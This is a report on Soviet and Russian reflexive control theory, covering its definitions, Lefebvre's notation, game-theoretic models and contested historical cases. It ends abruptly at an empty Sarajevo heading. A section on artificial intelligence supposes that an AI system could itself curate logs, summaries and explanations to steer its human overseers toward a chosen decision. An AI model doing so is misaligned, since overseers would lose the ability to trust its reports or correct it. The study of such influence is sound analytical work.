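# AI-enabled reflexive control of officials and human overseers of AI

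## What reflexive control is

Reflexive control is a theory of how to get an opponent to choose, by their own reasoning, the decision you want. Soviet researchers developed it from the early 1960s, and Russian officers were still writing about it in their professional journals in the late 2010s. The party trying to influence the decision, called the controller, supplies information or applies pressure chosen so that the target will reason their way to the decision the controller wants.

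Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, gives an example from October 1993, when members of Russia's parliament were occupying their building in Moscow in defiance of President Boris Yeltsin. The occupiers refused to leave for days, and their leaders would not come out even to address the supporters around the building, probably for fear that police in the crowd would seize them. On the day of a huge demonstration, the police let protesters overrun one of their communications posts. At the same time, the authorities broadcast a staged conversation between two senior Interior Ministry officers about storming the building, using an otherwise inactive frequency. One officer kept repeating that the troops must get "the Chechen", meaning the speaker of the parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, and kill him if they had to. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and Alexander Rutskoi,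 the former vice-president, appeared on the balcony and asked the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against both men.

Thomas's only source for this account was an Interior Ministry lieutenant, whose service would get the credit if it were true. Still, the account fits the definition of reflexive control. In it, the two leaders decided on their own to send the crowd to Ostankino, based on evidence that someone had fabricated for them.

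### The definition and its variants

Vladimir Lefebvre, the Soviet mathematician and psychologist who founded the theory, defined reflexive control as a process by which one enemy passes to another "the reasons or bases for making decisions". *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986), a study for the US Naval Postgraduate School, quotes a fuller version. In it, one side controls its opponent "not by blatant force" but by supplying grounds from which the opponent logically reaches a decision the first side chose in advance.

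Most later writers repeat an English definition of reflexive control as conveying "specially prepared information" to a partner or an opponent so that they voluntarily make the predetermined decision. Kamphuis (2018), in *Reflexive Control*, credits this wording to Thomas, but Chotikul had already quoted it in 1986, citing a 1984 report by Lefebvre. The word "partner" means that an ally, or the other side in a negotiation, can also be a target.

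Russian military writers kept the core of Lefebvre's definition but varied the details. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019) collects several decades of their definitions. In K. V. Tarakanov's 1974 version, which is almost the same as Lefebvre's, one side gives the enemy reasons from which the enemy infers a decision that the first side predetermined. Colonel S. Leonenko added in 1995 that the decision should be unfavourable to the enemy, which Lefebvre's "partner" wording does not require. V. N. Karankevich wrote in 2006 that the target is the person who makes the decisions, and that the information may be false or, under certain conditions, partly true. By 2017 the naval writer F. Chausov required only that the enemy act in a way "that is advantageous for our side". A 2018 dictionary of military terms gives both a narrow and a broad definition. One entry describes passing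 the enemy a "justification" for a predetermined decision, while another includes anything that makes the enemy fight below capacity or decide irrationally.

Reflexive control, defined narrowly, means giving someone selected information or pressure so that they reach, by their own reasoning, a decision the sender chose beforehand. An investigator can test, at least in principle, whether the sender had a particular decision in mind and whether the target reached it because of what the sender supplied. Broad definitions are not much use. If every act that leaves the enemy worse off counts as reflexive control, then so does a successful ambush, and no evidence could distinguish the theory from ordinary military skill.

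### The loop, step by step

The "reflex" in "reflexive control" refers to the controller's ability to imitate the opponent's thinking and predict what they will do, as Kamphuis explains. "Reflection" would be a closer word, because "reflex" misleads English readers, who tend to think of a knee jerk. Chotikul splits the term into a psychological half, reflection, and a half that comes from cybernetics, the science of controlling complex systems.

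The controller starts by studying the target. V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov, two senior Soviet officers, thought this required a deep knowledge of the enemy's politics, ideology, military doctrine, objectives, organisation and psychology. They thought it also required knowledge of the enemy leaders' personal qualities, relationships with one another and emotional state. Major General M. D. Ionov, one of the first Soviet military writers to take up the theory, thought the controller was much more likely to succeed after learning the enemy's original plan.

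The controller studies the target to reconstruct its "filter", the Russian writers' term for the stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to sort true information from false and useful from useless. People make decisions based on their picture of a situation, and the filter determines what gets into that picture. According to Thomas's summary of Leonenko, the controller's chief task is to find the weak link in the filter and exploit it. In the Moscow case, the weak link was presumably the habit of trusting messages that people believe they have overheard.

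A filter can include machines as well as people, which already worried Leonenko in 1995. He thought computers could process data quickly and accurately enough to expose a ruse, but lacked the intuition with which a person might sense that something is off. Thomas gives the example of Kosovo, where Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors and NATO fired at fake targets.

Next the controller sends something through the weak point, such as a forged or genuine document, a troop movement, a rumour or a threat. The controller must then let the target decide freely, because dictating the decision would not be reflexive control.

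Finally, the controller watches what the target does and adjusts. Chotikul draws the process as a closed loop, with information going out to the target and feedback coming back. On her account, Soviet experiments showed that reflexive control could work without feedback, which helps the controller measure the effect and correct mistakes but can be omitted where it is too expensive or too hard to arrange. Without feedback, however, the controller cannot know whether the target acted on the planted grounds or would have done the same thing anyway. Ionov also warned that an enemy who discovers the operation may begin a counter-operation.

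This is why the target must believe that the decision is their own. Chotikul describes the method as shaping the opponent's perceptions without letting them realise that their thoughts are not their own. A Russian article of 2012 on air and space defence, which Thomas cites, puts it from the other side: the target thinks the action is to their own advantage, when in fact it serves whoever is running the disinformation. A target who suspects planted evidence will discount it, or deliberately do something else. (One Russian definition, from 2002, has the enemy "knowingly" accepting a disadvantageous decision, which sits badly with all the others.)

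Reflexive control can be partly open. Ionov's methods include ultimatums, weapons tests and shows of force, and there is no point in hiding an ultimatum. But the controller must hide that they have already worked out the target's likely response and want the target to respond that way.

### How it differs from deception, persuasion and other neighbours

Deception is the concept closest to reflexive control. Kamphuis regards reflexive control as a refinement of *maskirovka*, the Russian practice of military deception, which covers camouflage, concealment, feints and disinformation. The US manual on military deception, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, defines it as misleading enemy decision-makers so that they take, or fail to take, specific actions, and has planners ask what the target will see, think and do. Both practices therefore aim at a chosen decision, but deception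 needs a false belief, whereas reflexive control can use accurate information. OTH Journal (2017) gives an example from the American Revolutionary War, in which General Nathanael Greene actually split his army to force General Cornwallis into a decision that suited Greene.

Persuasion changes a belief or attitude by argument or appeal. Reflexive control can leave a person's beliefs unchanged and use them to influence what the person does. In 2012 supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny received emails that promised instructions for a rally against Vladimir Putin. The attached document installed malicious software, which overwrote files and eventually crashed the computer. Thomas, who takes the episode from a book by the journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, counts it as reflexive control because the recipients opened the file to help their own cause and, in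 doing so, did what the authorities wanted. However, opening an attachment is a small decision on which to base such a theory, and a great deal of ordinary phishing would qualify by the same standard.

Reflexive control overlaps with manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in someone's reasoning or emotions, but it does not always need such weaknesses. Chotikul reports the Soviet view that the quality of an opponent's reasoning hardly matters as long as the controller can imitate it accurately. A careful official who draws the right conclusion from evidence that someone else picked is still a target of reflexive control.

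Under coercion, people know what the other side wants and give in to avoid something worse, as when they are ordered to leave a town by noon or face bombardment. In a method that Colonel S. A. Komov called distraction, the controller creates a real or imaginary threat to the enemy's flank or rear while the enemy is still preparing to attack, so that the enemy rethinks where to attack. This threat is as visible as the threat of bombardment, but the commander who changes the plan believes the new one is militarily sound.

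Reflexive control is harder to distinguish from "perception management". The US Defense Department's definition of that term, reproduced on the website Psywarrior, covers conveying or withholding selected information to influence the emotions, motives and reasoning of foreign audiences, and the official estimates of their leaders, so that they act in the originator's favour. For Thomas, the difference is between managing and controlling. A campaign to make a foreign public think well of an army is perception management. It would become reflexive control if its planners had designed it so that a particular minister, on reading the polls, would cancel a particular arms shipment.

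Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, has argued that Russian writers have partly replaced the term "reflexive control" with "perception management", borrowed from the West. Kamphuis sides with Thomas against this view, arguing that the Soviet concept is older than Western thinking about information operations. This argument is weak because people can still give an older idea a new name. The definitions from 2017 and 2018 that Thomas collects are better evidence that "reflexive control" remains in use.

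"Cognitive warfare" is the broadest of these terms. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from the alliance's chief scientist, describes activity that aims to alter behaviour without necessarily "knowing the outcome" or targeting specific audiences. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Giordano (2026) would measure its success by durable changes in how people think and behave, such as changes in their judgment of risk or their social cohesion. An attacker who floods a country with contradictory stories until its citizens stop trusting elections would fit that description. In reflexive control, the attacker would use the same stories to get a specific election official to postpone a vote.

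### How the theory developed

Commanders were influencing each other's decisions long before anyone had a theory of it, and the Russian army had a school of maskirovka (military deception) as early as 1904. The theory came out of computing. Soviet authorities at first rejected cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience but had accepted it by 1956, and the armed forces then wanted algorithms for making better decisions.

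Lefebvre was working on such algorithms in the early 1960s at a computer centre of the Ministry of Defence. His colleagues relied on game theory and on the principle of a guaranteed result, under which a commander's choice must not depend on what the enemy decides. According to Chotikul, Lefebvre proposed a different design in 1963, with one unit to simulate one's own decisions, a second to simulate the adversary's and a third to decide. When critics objected that this broke the principle, he answered with reflexive control. The adversary decides using information about the battlefield and the forces on it, so if you can change the information they receive, you can lead them to a choice that looks optimal to them but is optimal for you.

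A KGB agent named Panov produced a classified report on Lefebvre's work as early as 1968, and by Lefebvre's own account the subject became secret soon afterwards. Books by Tarakanov in 1974 and by Druzhinin and Kontorov in 1976 raised military interest, and Kamphuis dates the Soviet military's formal adoption of reflexive control to the late 1970s. Ionov, who began writing in the 1970s, had to call it "control of the enemy" because no Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term "reflexive control".

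Thomas divides the history of reflexive control into four periods. The work was mostly research until the late 1970s, and a practical phase then lasted into the early 1990s. A short "psychological-pedagogical" period ran until the mid-1990s, and a "psycho-social" one began at the end of the decade. The labels suggest that the focus shifted from mathematics and staff work to psychology and society at large.

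Western analysts took notice in the 1980s, largely through Lefebvre, who had by then moved to the United States. Chotikul's study is still useful for definitions and dates, but its explanation of Soviet behaviour by national character, which includes a theory about the swaddling of infants, has aged badly. Interest revived with the war in Ukraine. NSI's *Putin's Information Warfare in Ukraine* credits reflexive control with persuading the United States and its European allies to stay largely passive from 2014, which is a large claim about why several governments acted as they did.

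The English-language literature also depends on very few people, so a claim that appears in several places often has a single origin. Kamphuis, a Dutch army major, says he does not read Russian and uses Thomas in place of the originals. Thomas in turn draws on Russian officers who believed in reflexive control.

### Where artificial intelligence comes in

Lefebvre's successors assumed that human staff would do the studying, drafting and watching. AI systems can now do part of that work. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, summarise, translate and answer questions. An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and instructions to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one.

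In one form of AI-enabled reflexive control, people use AI to steer officials. The controller is a state or some other group, the target is a minister, a commander or a committee, and AI helps with profiling, writing or timing. Giordano already lists influence over an adversary's "decision cycles" among the offensive military uses of AI.

In the other case, the target is an overseer, a person with the duty and power to approve, correct or stop an AI system. Overseers rarely see the system's workings directly. They see logs, summaries, test results and the system's own explanations, and an outsider or the system itself can shape these.

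Some military personnel are already in a similar position. They keep the formal decision but use decision-support systems, software that gathers information, summarises it or recommends actions. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that these tools can contribute to misidentified targets or unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) observes that the growing autonomy of military AI directly shapes how people take part in decisions.

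When an overseer relies on an AI system's summary, one party supplies the grounds for a decision and another makes it, which is the arrangement Lefebvre had in mind. A bad summary can mislead the overseer by accident. It is reflexive control only if someone, or the AI system itself, selected what the overseer saw in order to obtain a particular decision. That will be hard to establish when the suspected controller is the AI system, because a slanted summary and a careless one can read exactly the same.

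## How the theory models an opponent's decision

To work out what would lead an opponent to a particular decision, Lefebvre modelled how each side pictures the situation and the other side's thinking, and the steps by which it gets from that picture to a decision. Russian officers later listed techniques for interfering with both the picture and the steps. Game theorists put the idea into a mathematical form that experiments can test.

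In a hypothetical example, a river has two crossings, one in the north and one in the south. The attacker, X, can cross at only one of them. The defender, Y, has a single reserve force and must choose which crossing to put it behind. X wants to cross wherever the reserve is not.

### Lefebvre's notation for nested pictures

Lefebvre writes T for the real situation and adds a letter for each party that forms a picture of it. If X is the attacker and Y is the defender, Tx is the attacker's picture of the situation, and Txy is the defender's picture of the attacker's picture. The last letter shows who holds the picture, so Txyx is what the attacker thinks the defender thinks the attacker believes. Lefebvre joins these terms with plus signs and calls the result a polynomial, although the plus signs only list pictures that exist side by side.

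In 1964 he gave similar indices to the other ingredients of a decision, which Chotikul lists as the goal, the doctrine, the map and the decision itself. "Doctrine" here means the rules by which a side solves its problems. A commander reaches a decision by applying the doctrine to the map to achieve the goal. X can act on any of these.

Suppose X plans to cross in the south and parks dummy bridging equipment in the north. The equipment is meant to change Ty, Y's own picture of the ground. If Y believes it is real, Y moves its reserve north.

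X can also act one layer up, on Y's picture of what X believes. Suppose instead that the reserve is in the south, that X knows this, and that X lets Y overhear a radio report placing it in the north. Y knows where the reserve is, so the report changes Txy but not Y's own picture of the ground. Y now believes that X is misinformed and will attack in the south, straight into the reserve. Y therefore leaves it there, and X crosses in the north. Checking the facts about the ground would not have revealed the deception, because Y already had them right.

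Chotikul reproduces Lefebvre's list of such operations. X can convey false information about the situation, create a goal for Y, create a doctrine for Y, or hand Y a finished decision. Lefebvre writes each of these as an arrow from the version X designed to the version in Y's head. For example, Tyx → Ty means that the picture X has in mind for Y becomes the picture Y has. The list also includes longer chains of letters, which only a controller who can keep track of that many layers can use. Chotikul thought the situation and the goal were the easiest to influence. The finished decision is an odd item on the list, because a target who simply accepts someone else's decision has not reasoned their way to it.

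The notation helps track who believes what, but it contains no probabilities, so X cannot use it to work out whether Y will fall for the dummy equipment. In *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*, Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014) credit Lefebvre with introducing the term "reflexive games" in 1965. They add that his publications discussed the effects only qualitatively and gave no general method for working out how such a game would end.

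### Degrees of reflex

Leonenko turned the layers into a scale, which Thomas describes. A side that acts without regard to the other side's behaviour has a degree of reflex of 0. A side at degree 1 predicts what the other will do but assumes the other is not predicting its actions in return. A side at degree 2 realises that its opponent is at degree 1 and takes this into account, and so on.

Suppose the reserve belongs in the north, according to the army manual. A defender at degree 0 follows the manual. An attacker at degree 1 predicts this and crosses in the south. A defender at degree 2 expects the southern crossing and moves the reserve south. An attacker at degree 3 expects that move and crosses in the north.

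The side with the highest degree of reflex does not always have the best chance of winning, although Thomas's account of the theory says it does. Suppose attacker X is at degree 3 and defender Y is at degree 0. X attacks at the northern crossing, where Y's reserve has been all along because Y followed the manual. X planned for an opponent who would try to anticipate the attack, and Y did not try. X benefits from thinking one step further than Y, but to do that X has to know how many steps Y takes. Chotikul warns that underestimating the opponent's "rank of reflection", Lefebvre's name for much the same scale, can seriously undermine an operation. Overestimating it, as X does here, can do just as much damage.

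Lefebvre applied the scale to whole countries. He told Chotikul that American society had a rank of 0 and Soviet society a rank of 1, and that the Soviet rank was rising quickly because of deliberate education. These ranks were his impressions, not measurements. A single rank for a whole country also seems doubtful, since two officers on the same staff can have different ranks.

### What the lists of techniques have in common

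Commanders needed something more practical than a notation, so Ionov gave them four methods: applying power pressure, giving false information about the situation, influencing the enemy's decision-making algorithm, and changing the time the enemy has to decide. Power pressure includes raising the alert status of forces and threatening sanctions, but also showing mercy to an enemy's ally that has stopped fighting. False information measures include deliberately losing critical documents and abandoning one position to reinforce another. A commander can influence the algorithm by publishing a distorted version of their own doctrine or holding exercises that look routine. They can alter the timing by attacking unexpectedly, or by supplying details of a similar past conflict so that the enemy reasons by analogy and decides too hastily.

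In 1997, Komov gave a longer list of what he called "intellectual" methods of information warfare. Paralysis means making the enemy perceive a threat to a vital interest, and exhaustion means getting the enemy to waste resources on useless operations. Division means convincing the enemy that it must act against its coalition's interests. Pacification means passing off preparations for an attack as scheduled training. Thomas's version of the list uses "overload" twice, once for sending a lot of conflicting information and once for sending too many messages of any kind.

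In 1987, the American analyst Clifford Reid drew up ten categories of reflexive control techniques, using only Soviet sources. His categories are the closest to Lefebvre's notation because he mostly sorts techniques by the picture they alter. For instance, the overheard radio report belongs under transferring "an image of one's own perception of the situation". Thomas thinks the first seven categories are essentially deception. The other three are controlling a fight between two others as a third party, controlling an opponent who is attempting reflexive control, and controlling an opponent whose doctrine is game theory.

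Most of these techniques change one of four things. The grouping below is rough, because a threat can change both someone's picture of the situation and their goal.

| What the controller changes | Ionov | Komov | Reid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's picture of the situation | False information, such as mock installations and "lost" documents | Deception, pacification | Image of the situation; image of one's own perception |
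| The target's goal | Power pressure, such as ultimatums and shows of force | Distraction, paralysis, deterrence, provocation, division | Creation of a goal for the opponent |
| The target's procedure for deciding | A distorted doctrine, exercises that look routine | Suggestion (legal, moral or ideological) | False image of one's own doctrine |
| The target's time and attention | Surprise, misleading precedents | Overload | None |

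Neither Reid's list nor Lefebvre's notation has a separate category for time. The notation records what people believe but not how long they have to think about it. Komov's "exhaustion" does not fit well anywhere, because it wears down forces more than it changes a decision. His "pressure" does not fit well either. It means discrediting a government in the eyes of its own population, and has little in common with Ionov's "pressure".

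The lists also include items outside the narrow definition of reflexive control. Ionov counts strikes on key figures and command systems as influence on the decision-making algorithm. Lefebvre called this "destructive" reflexive control, which paralyses or neutralises the enemy's decision-making procedures. He distinguished it from "constructive" reflexive control, which leads the enemy to a decision that suits the controller.

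### What a feint is worth

The river example can show how much a controller gains from knowing the target. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time if the reserve is at the other crossing and 20% of the time if the reserve meets it. X stages a feint and predicts how Y will read it, and therefore where the reserve will go. Call the accuracy of this prediction *a*. With probability *a*, X is right and attacks the undefended crossing. With probability 1 − *a*, X is wrong and runs into the reserve. The overall chance of success is

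0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*.

If X's prediction is no better than a coin toss (*a* = 0.5), the attack succeeds half the time. At *a* = 0.9, it succeeds 74% of the time. Every ten percentage points of accuracy add six points to the success rate. The maximum is 80%, because even an attack on the right crossing can fail.

The feint affects the result only through *a*. It gives Y something to react to, and X may know how Y tends to react to similar feints. If X cannot predict how Y will read the feint, X gains nothing by staging it.

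Y can keep *a* at 0.5 by ignoring the feint and tossing a coin, and then X's chance stays at 50% however well X knows Y. X can also guarantee 50%, whatever Y does, by tossing a coin. Lefebvre's colleagues in the 1960s insisted on this kind of guarantee, and he was in effect proposing to gamble on doing better.

By randomising, though, Y gives up the benefit of its scouts' advice. If the scouts can identify the real crossing 70% of the time, following their advice cuts X's chance to 38%, twelve points lower than if Y tosses a coin. It is therefore reasonable for commanders to trust their scouts, and a feint takes advantage of that trust.

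Randomising is not a complete defence either, because the right odds depend on the stakes. Suppose X convinces Y that losing the northern crossing would be twice as bad as losing the southern one, when in fact they matter equally. Under standard game theory, Y should then guard the north seven times out of nine, since at those odds an attacker who shared Y's view of the stakes would do equally well at either crossing. X, who knows the crossings matter equally, attacks in the south and succeeds about 67% of the time, without having to predict which crossing Y will guard on any given occasion. This is one way to control an opponent whose doctrine is game theory, the last of Reid's categories.

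In 1999, Chausov proposed a measure of the risk. He compared a plan's guaranteed effectiveness, the least it can achieve whatever the enemy does, with its projected effectiveness, what the commander expects it to achieve. For an attacker who predicts with 90% accuracy, guaranteed effectiveness is 20% and projected effectiveness is 74%. The 54-point difference depends on the enemy behaving as the attacker expects.

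X can lose those points if Y sees through the feint and puts the reserve where X is going. Let *d* be the probability that this happens. X's chance of success is then 0.74 − 0.54*d*, which falls below the 50% available from a coin toss once *d* exceeds about 0.44. So even a feint that works on nine out of ten unsuspecting defenders does worse than a coin toss if nearly half of all defenders would see through it.

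### Reflexive games and level-k reasoning

Game theorists often assume common knowledge, meaning that every player knows the rules and the payoffs, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. This assumption lets them predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. At the river, with equal stakes, the equilibrium is for both sides to toss a coin. Such a game leaves little room for reflexive control because no player has mistaken beliefs.

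*Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) surveys what happens without that assumption and distinguishes two kinds of thinking about an opponent. Informational reflexion concerns the uncertain facts and what the others know about them, such as whether Y realises that the bridging equipment is fake. Strategic reflexion concerns how the others choose, given what they know, such as whether Y will follow the manual. The dummy equipment and the radio report were meant to change Y's informational reflexion, whereas the attacker who counted on the manual relied on strategic reflexion.

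In Novikov and colleagues' model of informational reflexion, each player has a tree of beliefs, with beliefs about the facts at the first level, beliefs about other players' beliefs at the next, and so on. The tree also contains players who are not real, called "phantom agents". In the radio example, Y prepared for an X who thought the reserve was in the north. No such X existed, but Y's belief in one determined where the reserve stayed. The solution to the game is an informational equilibrium, in which every player, real or phantom, makes the best choice given their own beliefs. Unlike Lefebvre's notation, this can give a definite prediction, provided that the tree reduces to a finite number of players and someone can specify what they all believe.

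Russian researchers have applied this kind of mathematics to combat. *Game-theoretic and reflexive combat models* (Korepanov, Chkhartishvili and Shumov, 2022) works out the conditions under which controlling information raises a player's payoff. *Game-theoretical modeling of confrontation between the parties based on the reflexive control*, by Vasiliev, Kazakov and Tarakanov of a Russian air force academy, uses a model of reflexive control to assign weapons to targets. Both papers show what follows if an opponent reasons in the assumed way, but experiments are needed to test whether real opponents do.

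In experiments, people often do not choose the Nash equilibrium. Novikov and Chkhartishvili give several possible reasons. The equilibrium may be too hard to calculate, the players may doubt that their opponents will calculate it, they may lack information, or the game may have more than one equilibrium. When people play a game only once, they also have no time to correct their mistakes.

Level-k models, which date from the mid-1990s, describe such players better. A player of rank 0 chooses at random, a player of rank 1 makes the best response to players of rank 0, a player of rank 2 does the same against players of rank 1, and so on without limit. This hierarchy closely resembles Leonenko's degrees of reflex, but researchers who use level-k models estimate from real data how many people are at each rank.

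These models usually allow only ranks 0, 1 and 2, and researchers estimate the share of players at each rank that best fits the data. The familiar idea that people think about two steps ahead is therefore partly an assumption of the model. Cognitive hierarchy models, introduced in 2002, either set no limit or stop at about rank 7. They assume that ranks follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts that depends only on the average. With an average of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, about 22% of players would have rank 0, 33% rank 1, 25% rank 2 and 19% a higher rank. Players are also assumed to believe that everyone else thinks less deeply than they do. In this example, a player of rank 2 would believe that 40% of the others had rank 0 and 60% had rank 1.

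The theory's predictions depend heavily on what it assumes about rank 0. Novikov and colleagues cite work in which researchers greatly improved their predictions by replacing rank 0's random choices with more realistic ones, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. Many people play at rank 0, and every higher rank responds, directly or indirectly, to what rank 0 does. For an army, the equivalent of rank 0 is probably following the manual or repeating what the commander did last time. A controller may well learn more by studying those habits than by adding another layer of "they think that I think".

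People also make mistakes, and they make them more often when the options are close in value. Quantal response models represent this by making the probability of each option proportional to e^(λ × value), where λ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in value. If one option is worth 0.6 more than the other, someone with λ = 1 picks the better one 65% of the time, and someone with λ = 5 picks it 95% of the time. These mistakes limit how well anyone can predict a person's choice. If Y behaved like this at the river, an attacker who understood Y's reasoning perfectly would succeed only 59% of the time with λ = 1 and 77% with λ = 5.

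### Where the models break down

X rarely knows how deeply Y thinks. Suppose some defenders take the feint at face value and move the reserve north, others think one step further and keep it in the south, others think two steps further and move it north after all, and so on. If the number of extra steps followed the Poisson distribution above, with its average of 1.5, about 52.5% of defenders would move the reserve north and 47.5% would keep it in the south. X could then succeed at most 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Knowing how deeply people think on average is therefore almost useless here, and X needs evidence about this particular defender. *Reflexive models of decision-making* (Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2004) offers a way to determine how deep reflexion should go, but only for some cases.

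The models also treat Y as a single mind, although many important decisions are made by a cabinet, a staff or an alliance. Ionov recognised that a coalition was a much more complex target, whose stability varied with conditions in each member state. In 2005, two Russian officers, A. V. Raskin and V. S. Pelyak, suggested that the controller should identify the main decision-makers in various situations and send each of them suitable information (quoted in Yüksel, 2023, *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*). Their proposal reduces the group to a few individuals but does not explain how those individuals' views combine.

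A committee can be harder or easier to steer than one person, depending on its rules. Take three members, each with a 70% chance of reading the feint as X predicts, independently of the others. If the majority decides, X's prediction is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single member. If X needs all three to agree to move the reserve, the figure falls to 34%. But if X wants the reserve to stay where it is and the committee can move it only by a unanimous vote, X needs to fool just one member, and will do so 97% of the time. Real members talk to each other, so one who spots the trick may warn the rest, and a respected one who falls for it may persuade the others.

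Lefebvre later developed a theory of group decisions that takes such relationships into account. *Emotionally Colorful Reflexive Games* (Tarasenko, 2011) uses it to model a director, *d*, in conflict with three allied advisers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The theory treats alliance as multiplication, which keeps only what the allies have in common, and conflict as addition, which keeps the influence of both sides. The whole group is therefore written as *abc* + *d*. Each person exerts an emotional influence, coded as three yes-or-no values for pleasure, arousal and dominance. Adviser *a* pushes for 101, *b* for 100 and *c* for 010.

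From *a*'s point of view, *b* and *c* have nothing in common, so their joint influence is zero and *a* adopts whatever position the director pushes. The same happens to *b*. Only *c* keeps a little freedom, because *a* and *b* agree on the first value. This result is calculated from assumed rules rather than observed in a real group, though it is plausible that divided advisers are easy to lead. A controller would also have to know who was allied with whom and what each was pushing for.

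The controller, X, relies on the target, Y, reacting to evidence in a known way, but a Y who suspects control also asks why X let Y see the evidence. Chotikul recommends never repeating a technique, so that the opponent cannot work out the method and prepare for it. This also makes it harder for X to learn how Y reacts, since X never sees Y respond to the same technique twice.

Suspicion protects Y only if X does not know about it. If X knows that Y dismisses anything obvious as a feint, X can assemble real bridging equipment in the north, in plain view, and then cross there. This is one form of what Reid called control over an opponent who is using reflexive control. An attacker who predicts the defender with 90% accuracy does equally well whether the defender is suspicious or trusting. But suspicion is hard for X to observe, and Y has good reason to hide it.

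Russian officers disagreed about whether reflexive control worked. V. I. Orlyansky, whose articles Yüksel summarises, admired the theory but wrote in 2008 that the effectiveness of using information to influence particular people or populations was "estimated today as rather low". He thought it was probably too early to claim that such methods existed. Yüksel notes that Orlyansky's side of the debate was sceptical of information warfare in general, so his doubts may partly reflect a preference for conventional weapons. Even so, he was asking for evidence that anyone can predict a real commander much better than chance, which the formulas do not provide.

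## What the historical cases show

Many accounts of reflexive control follow one pattern. A sender planted some information, the target then did something that suited the sender, and the writer concludes that the information worked. But a defender who keeps the reserve at the northern crossing after seeing a feint there may only be following the manual. To tell the difference, an investigator needs:

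1. evidence of a plan, meaning that the sender had a particular decision in mind beforehand;
2. evidence that the message reached the people who made the decision;
3. evidence that it changed the decision, such as minutes in which they relied on it;
4. a comparison with what they would have done anyway.

Writers most often leave out the comparison, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose an analyst thinks beforehand that an operation has an even chance of working, and that if it works the target is certain to make the desired decision. Let *q* be the probability that the target makes the same decision even if the operation fails. Once the target has made the decision, the probability that the operation worked is

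0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*).

An analyst who starts out 50% confident that the operation worked should become 91% confident if the target was unlikely to act this way unprompted (*q* = 0.1), but only 53% confident if the target was very likely to do so (*q* = 0.9). An investigator can't rerun history to measure *q*, but can look at what the target was doing before the message arrived and what other reasons they had to act.

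### Two cases from the Cold War

During the 1960s the Soviet Union drove fake intercontinental missiles through Moscow on parade days. According to Thomas, the planners knew that foreign military attachés watched the parades closely and would report what they saw. The fakes had huge nose cones, which suggested that each missile carried several warheads, and the planners left supporting evidence for any intelligence service that looked further. Thomas says they wanted the West to overrate Soviet missiles and foreign scientists to waste time trying to copy technology that did not exist.

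A dummy missile on parade is little evidence of deception by itself, since hardly any army would drive a fuelled and armed missile past its own leaders. But *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars* (King, 2017) cites a newspaper report that the Soviets had abandoned the GR-1 project the year before they showed the missile in Red Square in 1965. That is decent evidence that they intended to deceive, and the attachés very probably reported the missile to their governments.

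The Soviet missile parades were deception, but nobody has shown that they controlled anyone's decisions. Thomas relies on a 1999 article in the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets*, and he names no laboratory that followed the false lead and no government that changed its plans. It is also unclear which decision the planners wanted the West to make. If the West overrated Soviet missiles, it might have become more cautious or built more missiles of its own.

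In the second case, the supposed target was the Soviet Union. Thomas reports that some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, as a classic American use of reflexive control. They believe the United States exaggerated its progress so that Soviet leaders would decide to keep up, and that the attempt exhausted the Soviet economy. Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at the General Staff Academy, believed that American information weapons had done more than any other weapon to bring down the Soviet Union. King repeats the story of the exhausting race as fact.

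Evidence from Soviet archives weighs against the claim that the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) pushed the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* summarises the work of several scholars who found no panicked response and no resulting economic depletion. Soviet leaders thought the United States would probably never deploy such a missile defence system. If it did, they planned to respond with more missiles or cheap ways of defeating the defences, rather than a matching system. Pavel Podvig (2013), who studied official Soviet documents, found that the military, the defence industry and the political leadership never shared a single view of SDI. The programme did affect Soviet policy, but he judged that it seriously complicated arms control. His later article, *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, also concludes that SDI caused serious concern but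 was not decisive in the negotiations.

Soviet leaders certainly received the message, but they did not make the decision that the bankruptcy story requires. Neither Thomas nor King cites an American plan to bankrupt them. The belief in such a plan may have mattered more than SDI itself. According to Thomas, some Russians were asking by 2004 whether the idea of information warfare was another American trick to make them spend vast sums on technology beyond their reach.

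### The radio talk in Moscow, 1993

The staged conversation about storming the Moscow parliament building is the neatest story in the literature. The best evidence for it is that Khasbulatov and Rutskoi came out within minutes of the broadcast and sent the crowd to the television station. They could plausibly have heard the broadcast, because their supporters had just overrun a police communications post.

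The evidence of a plan is much weaker. It rests on the word of one lieutenant cited by Thomas, and the planners' goal is unclear. Thomas says the operation was meant to get the occupiers out of the building, and that it violated Yeltsin's explicit orders. He treats the call to seize Ostankino as proof that the operation worked, but if the planners only wanted to frighten the leaders into leaving, the call was just lucky for them.

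The reasoning attributed to the two leaders is also odd. Someone who believes that troops are about to storm the building and kill him has good reason to keep a large, friendly crowd around it. Sending the crowd away makes more sense if he thinks he is winning, and the leaders had just watched their supporters overrun a police post. They might have called for an attack on the television station that day without hearing any broadcast. The case is possible, and some version of it is even likely, but it is weak evidence.

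### The Sarajevo market, 1995

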